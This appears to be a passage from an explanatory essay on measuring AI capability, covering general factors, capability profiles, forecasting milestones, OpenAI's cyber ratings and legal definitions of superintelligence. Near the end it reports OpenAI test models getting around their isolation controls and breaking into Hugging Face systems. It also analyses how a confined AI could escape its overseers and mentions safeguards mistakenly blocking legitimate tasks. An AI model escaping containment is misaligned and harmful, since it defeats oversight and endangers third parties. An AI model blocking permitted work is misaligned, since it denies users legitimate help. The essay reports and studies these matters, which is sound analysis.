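More recent work has found an even stronger first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance in a set of frontier models.

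Part of this agreement comes from mixing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age.

The results also depend on which tests are used. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* attributes its single factor partly to a fault in current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted almost 16,000 research papers on language models into 14 areas of ability. Language meaning and reasoning each appeared in over a fifth of the papers, while six areas appeared in fewer than 2%. A serious weakness in one of the neglected areas could have little effect on a model's usual scores.

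*AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance across 83 models in six kinds of creative work. The factor remained after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. So two sets of tests can each have one dominant factor without measuring the same ability.

The number of factors also depends on the method and the models. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023. One found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and the other found only a general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that factor analysis sets aside some of the variation in each benchmark as error specific to that benchmark, while principal component analysis mixes this error into its estimates of capability.

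Even a very strong general factor would not prove that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on many different tasks, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once.

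Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, because a company that concentrated on coding agents did not also get exceptional mathematics. If that is right, general progress alone will not close a gap in a model's abilities, and somebody will have to work on it specifically.

### What happens when a person takes the tests

The person in the table has a sum of 100, halfway between the weaker and stronger models. Someone who saw only the sum might call the person and an average model equally capable. But the person's puzzle score is 80 points higher than their other score, while no model's two scores differ by more than 10. Adding the person to the analysis lowers the first component's share from 96% to 64% and raises the second's from 4% to 36%, even though the models' scores stay the same.

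Real test scores have shown a similar contrast. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, educated people working outside their field score about 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best models score around 95%. Yet most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles that many models have done poorly on, so no single ranking of tasks by difficulty can fit both groups.

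In the summer of 2026, researchers fitted people and models together using four abilities instead of one. Models were ahead of every group of people in scientific knowledge, but human experts still led on abstract puzzles. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The analysis came before GPT-6 Astra, so the experts' lead on puzzles may not have lasted.

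The single-score results and the profiles therefore do not conflict. When every model scores poorly on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues' formula assigns the benchmark a high difficulty and leaves the models' capabilities unchanged. It would treat the weaknesses that all six models shared in *Using profiles of cognitive capability* the same way, as difficult benchmarks. The formula would need a different set of difficulties for people, so a single factor can show that one model is better than another but gives no reason to place people on the same scale.

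### What each method can predict

Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model that takes their ratings of a question's demands and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared these programs with fine-tuned language models and with programs that used numerical summaries of the question's text. On familiar kinds of question, the demand-based programs separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative and gave more accurate probabilities. On new tasks and benchmarks, they did substantially better than the alternatives.

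This is stronger evidence for rating the questions than for summarising the model, because the program learns from the model's record on rated questions and does not need the finished profile. Comparing a question directly with the 18 abilities also gives a prediction, but Zhou and colleagues consider the trained program better.

The single number predicts a model's average score on a whole benchmark, which is different from what the profiles predict, so we can't tell which method is more accurate by comparing their published results.

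| Method | What it needs | What it helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| Single number, Ho and colleagues | At least four benchmark scores for each model | Average scores on other benchmarks, and which model is ahead |
| Trained program, Zhou and colleagues | A model's answers to rated questions | Success on a particular question |
| Workplace profile, *Using profiles of cognitive capability* | Answers to rated questions, and workers' views of what their jobs require | Which kinds of work are worth trying first |
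| Human scale, Romero and colleagues | Human test results, extended to the world population | How rare a given level of ability is among people |
| Checklist, Hendrycks and colleagues | Separate tests of each ability | How close a model is to an educated adult on the listed abilities |

The workplace scores are only a guide to where to begin. The researchers asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work, and planning was near the top for almost every activity. A model that plans poorly might therefore struggle in many jobs, but the scores rank systems and do not give a probability of success. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that their total does not directly predict automation.

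Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence, by plotting a model's success against the difficulty of tasks of every kind. Suppose two models each complete half of all tasks. One completes the easier half and fails the rest, while the other fails some trivial tasks and completes some very hard ones. Dhar and colleagues count the first as more general, and its failures are also easier to predict. But this measure requires agreement about which tasks are easy. A model that looks erratic when people rank the tasks might look orderly when the tasks are ranked by how difficult they are for models.

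### Where the profiles disagree

Profiles of similar models can give different impressions of the same ability. *Using profiles of cognitive capability* reports general facts as the strongest area. Hendrycks and colleagues also give GPT-5 nine out of ten for general knowledge, but only four for retrieving memories, a score that accounts for how often a model makes things up. A model can know many facts and still be a poor source for them, so whether its memory counts as a strength depends on what the test penalises.

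The lists reflect different views about which human abilities are worth measuring in a machine. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed because they consider them uninformative for AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues include both. Excluding them would raise GPT-5's total to 62.5%.

### When the tests are too easy

Measuring a profile, like measuring a time horizon, requires questions hard enough for the model to fail some of them. Suppose a system has an ability of 7 in one field and 9 in another, but the hardest questions in both are at level 5. On a logistic curve with a slope of 2, it would answer about 98% of the hardest questions correctly in the first field and nearly 100% in the second. A few faulty questions would be enough to hide this difference, so an uneven profile could look even just because the tests were too easy.

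No question used for the workplace profiles reached level 5 on any of the eight abilities, and only a few reached level 4, so the average of 5.59 for factual memory is higher than the level of any question in the test. Estimates that high depend partly on the researchers' starting assumptions about how able the models were likely to be.

Zhou and colleagues' scales have no upper limit, and anyone can add harder questions without changing older models' results much. Somebody still has to write those questions and check the answers, which becomes difficult once the models' knowledge exceeds that of the people setting the test.

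A scale based on human performance also has an upper limit. With a base of 10 and about 8 billion people, a question that only one living person could answer would be at level 9.9. If nobody could answer it, *p* would be zero and the formula would give no finite level. The scale can therefore show that a model has passed everyone, but not by how much.

Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist has a much lower ceiling, because full marks require only the mathematics of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all ten points in 2025, so the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 could not have raised the mathematics score of GPT-5's successor.

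## What the labels are used for in forecasts, safety rules and law

A classification can be too crude to describe a language model and still be good enough to act on. Forecasters need milestones they can date, safety teams need to know when to tighten security, and courts need a rule they can apply to a particular system. These groups classify systems quite differently, and forecasters stay closest to Vinge's distinction.

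### Speed and skill in the AI 2027 milestones

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of its supporting documents, defines four milestones along the way.

A superhuman coder does the coding involved in AI research as well as the best coder at the company that built it. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for each of its human researchers, using only 5% of its computing budget, and each agent must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the top coder. That equals 900 top coders per researcher. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for the whole job of AI research, including deciding which experiments to run.

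A superintelligent AI researcher must also be far more skilled than any person. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure skill gaps in doublings, and the system must be twice as far above the company's best researcher as that researcher is above the median one. If the best researcher is four times as skilled as the median (two doublings), the system must be four doublings above the best, or 16 times as skilled. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends roughly this standard to every cognitive task.

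The last column of the table gives their estimate of how many times faster AI software would improve with each system than without AI help.

| Milestone | Speed and copies | Skill | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 30 times each | Equal to the best coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 30 times each | Equal to the best researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 30 times each | Far above the best researcher | 250 |
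| ASI | Roughly as above | Far above the best professional at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

Within a single job, the superhuman coder and researcher are close to weakly superhuman, while the superintelligent researcher is meant to be strongly superhuman. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The estimated research speedup rises from 5 times with the coder to 250 times with the superintelligent researcher. This rise comes mostly from wider and then greater skill, because the required speed and number of copies stay the same.

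They are also much less certain about the later steps. They estimate that humans working without AI help would typically need four years to get from the coder to the researcher, and 95 years to get from the superintelligent researcher to ASI. Their 80% range for that last step runs from 2.4 to a million years. They acknowledge that the whole forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

The definitions measure speed by the time taken to finish a task, which avoids the common mistake of measuring how fast an agent writes or thinks. The measure of skill is less clear, because Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly equate it with the value of a researcher's labour, and a system worth 16 top researchers might simply do 16 times as much work. It would have a higher ceiling only if it reached results beyond all of them.

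Present systems are well short of even the first milestone. Jarred Sumner estimates that the Bun port went about 33 times as fast as it would have with three engineers, but that took about 64 copies working together on an unusually suitable task. A superhuman coder needs similar speed from every agent.

A later model by AI Futures (2025) uses a milestone called Automated Coder, the full automation of coding. This milestone is hard for an uneven system to reach, because an agent that needs a person for one step out of fifty has not automated the job, however fast it does the others. In the new model, full automation comes about three to five years later than in the old one, largely because the forecasters expected AI to help less before that point. Its definition of superintelligence is also looser. The system must be much better than the best humans at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, which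 allows a few weaknesses that the earlier wording excluded.

### Small advantages that multiply

Steve Newman's Second Thoughts essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, is about the period when AI is modestly better than people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. He argues that modest advantages could matter a great deal because they multiply. If a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long as it should, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have plans within plans, so this can happen at several levels. A worker who is 20% more efficient at each of five levels finishes about 2.5 times as fast, and at ten levels about six times as fast.

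He illustrates this with a puzzle about how far a fly travels. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while the fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. Someone could add up the legs of the fly's journey as an infinite series, but it is much easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

A better method shortens the time needed to solve a puzzle, so the time taken on one puzzle doesn't show whether the solver is a better planner or a faster thinker, although the better planner's lead would grow with the complexity of the work. Newman retells the story that the mathematician John von Neumann gave the answer at once. When someone said he must know the trick, he replied that he had simply summed the series.

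Newman could not say whether a superintelligent system would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people in AI research. The answer depends on how often people miss breakthroughs that the available data would support, and how often they have to do a lot of routine work before a breakthrough is possible. He treats tirelessness and the ability to clone a team member who has become a bottleneck as advantages separate from intelligence. These might make AI systems several times as productive as equally intelligent people.

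His definition doesn't fit the systems of 2026 well, because they are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. Multiplication can also work against an uneven system, because a poor choice about the overall plan wastes good work on the details. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering competently, but they had settled on weak ideas within hours.

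### Safety levels for each field

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model separately in each field where it might cause severe harm. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*, a High rating means a model could worsen existing threats, and a Critical rating means it could create new ways to cause serious harm. The detailed criteria do not compare models with people, although the two ratings sound like they separate a difference in degree from a difference in kind.

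OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Human experts can find and exploit such flaws too, so a model that crosses this threshold may be no better than they are, but someone who runs it no longer needs their help.

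OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the same precautionary approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

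Rating abilities separately lets a developer restrict one and release the rest. OpenAI describes Astra as its most capable broadly deployed model in *Safety overview* (2026), but limited access to its strongest cyber tools. But the safeguards might also mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, OpenAI warned, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

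These ratings amount to a capability profile, but it covers only dangerous fields and mostly leaves out speed and numbers. The cyber threshold doesn't include a rate, so two models could both meet it while one produces a hundred times as many exploits a day. That difference would matter to defenders, who need time to repair each flaw.

A model can also be more dangerous than its test results suggest when attackers can make many more attempts than testers did. Suppose a model breaks into one kind of hardened system once in every 200 attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 95% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 99% chance of at least one. A rating is informative only if the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would.

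OpenAI included speed in one threshold in the 2025 version of its framework. A model could reach the Critical level in AI self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. As with any profile, someone has to choose which capabilities to list, and in the same revision OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, at which Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI systems outperformed human experts.

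### What counts as superintelligence in law

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in US government usage. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the new term incorporates the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A spam filter would qualify, so the official US meaning of the term now has little to do with exceeding human abilities.

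The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for legislation. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that only Congress can adopt one, and that a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover. Trump has continued to promote the name. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports his claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission will soon make it mandatory.

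On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and to have outside evaluators assess these controls. Arnold & Porter quote a passage that extends the same steps to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". The commitments apply without anyone first having to decide whether a model is superintelligent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a single method of testing.

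Campaigners use a far stricter definition. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Such a ban would probably cover no existing system, whereas one that used the executive order's definition would cover spam filters. The campaigners' definition could also miss a model that was extremely dangerous in two or three fields but mediocre in many others.

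Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest this, and regulators can also designate models below the threshold. Companies can calculate the number before they train a model, because training takes about six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

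This rule treats capability as a single scale, which is easier to defend when comparing models with one another than when comparing them with people. But the figure stays the same when an operator lets a model reason for longer, improves the software around it or runs a thousand copies. Performance can improve without any new training, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC games nearly tripled.

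Lawmakers could instead regulate what AI systems are doing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that a revised American bill would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and undergo audits of it. Recursive self-improvement here means using AI systems to develop their own successors largely without people. To apply such a rule, officials would need to know how much of the development work people still do, which is easier to establish than whether the system is smarter than people.

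### Vinge's prisoner with uneven abilities

Vinge introduced the idea of weak superhumanity to argue that people could not safely confine a fast mind, and parts of that argument depend only on speed. Between two messages from the people confining it, the mind could review everything it had learned so far and write a thousand drafts of a reply. A fast but unreliable mind could do this too, as long as it could recognise its own mistakes and try again.

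But the prisoner can't find out whether a piece of advice will work on the masters without sending it, and retrying is risky because a failed attempt may alert them. The prisoner also needs to understand what the masters want and what would make them suspicious, and has to pursue one plan for years without a serious blunder. All of this takes at least the judgement of a competent person. Vinge could also assume that a person locked in a house would want to leave, which we can't assume of a machine.

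A model that sometimes lapses in planning or judgement would therefore be less likely than Vinge's prisoner to carry out such a plan. Its speed would also help it less. Astra thinks 16 times as fast as a human thinks in words, so it gets about 16 days of thinking for each day its overseers take to reply, while Vinge's prisoner gets more than 2,700 years.

But an uneven system may be able to escape without persuading anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Financial Express describes the incident in its report on Astra, which was not involved. The models escaped through technical skill, without matching people at everything else. Overseers would underestimate such a system if they judged it by its worst scores, so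 they need to consider which abilities each escape route requires.

Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than unrestricted machines, so competition would favour the unrestricted ones. Astra's mistaken interruptions are a small example of this loss of capability. But if a system's dangerous abilities lie in a few fields, developers can restrict those abilities and keep most of its usefulness. This is hardest in fields such as cybersecurity, where finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.
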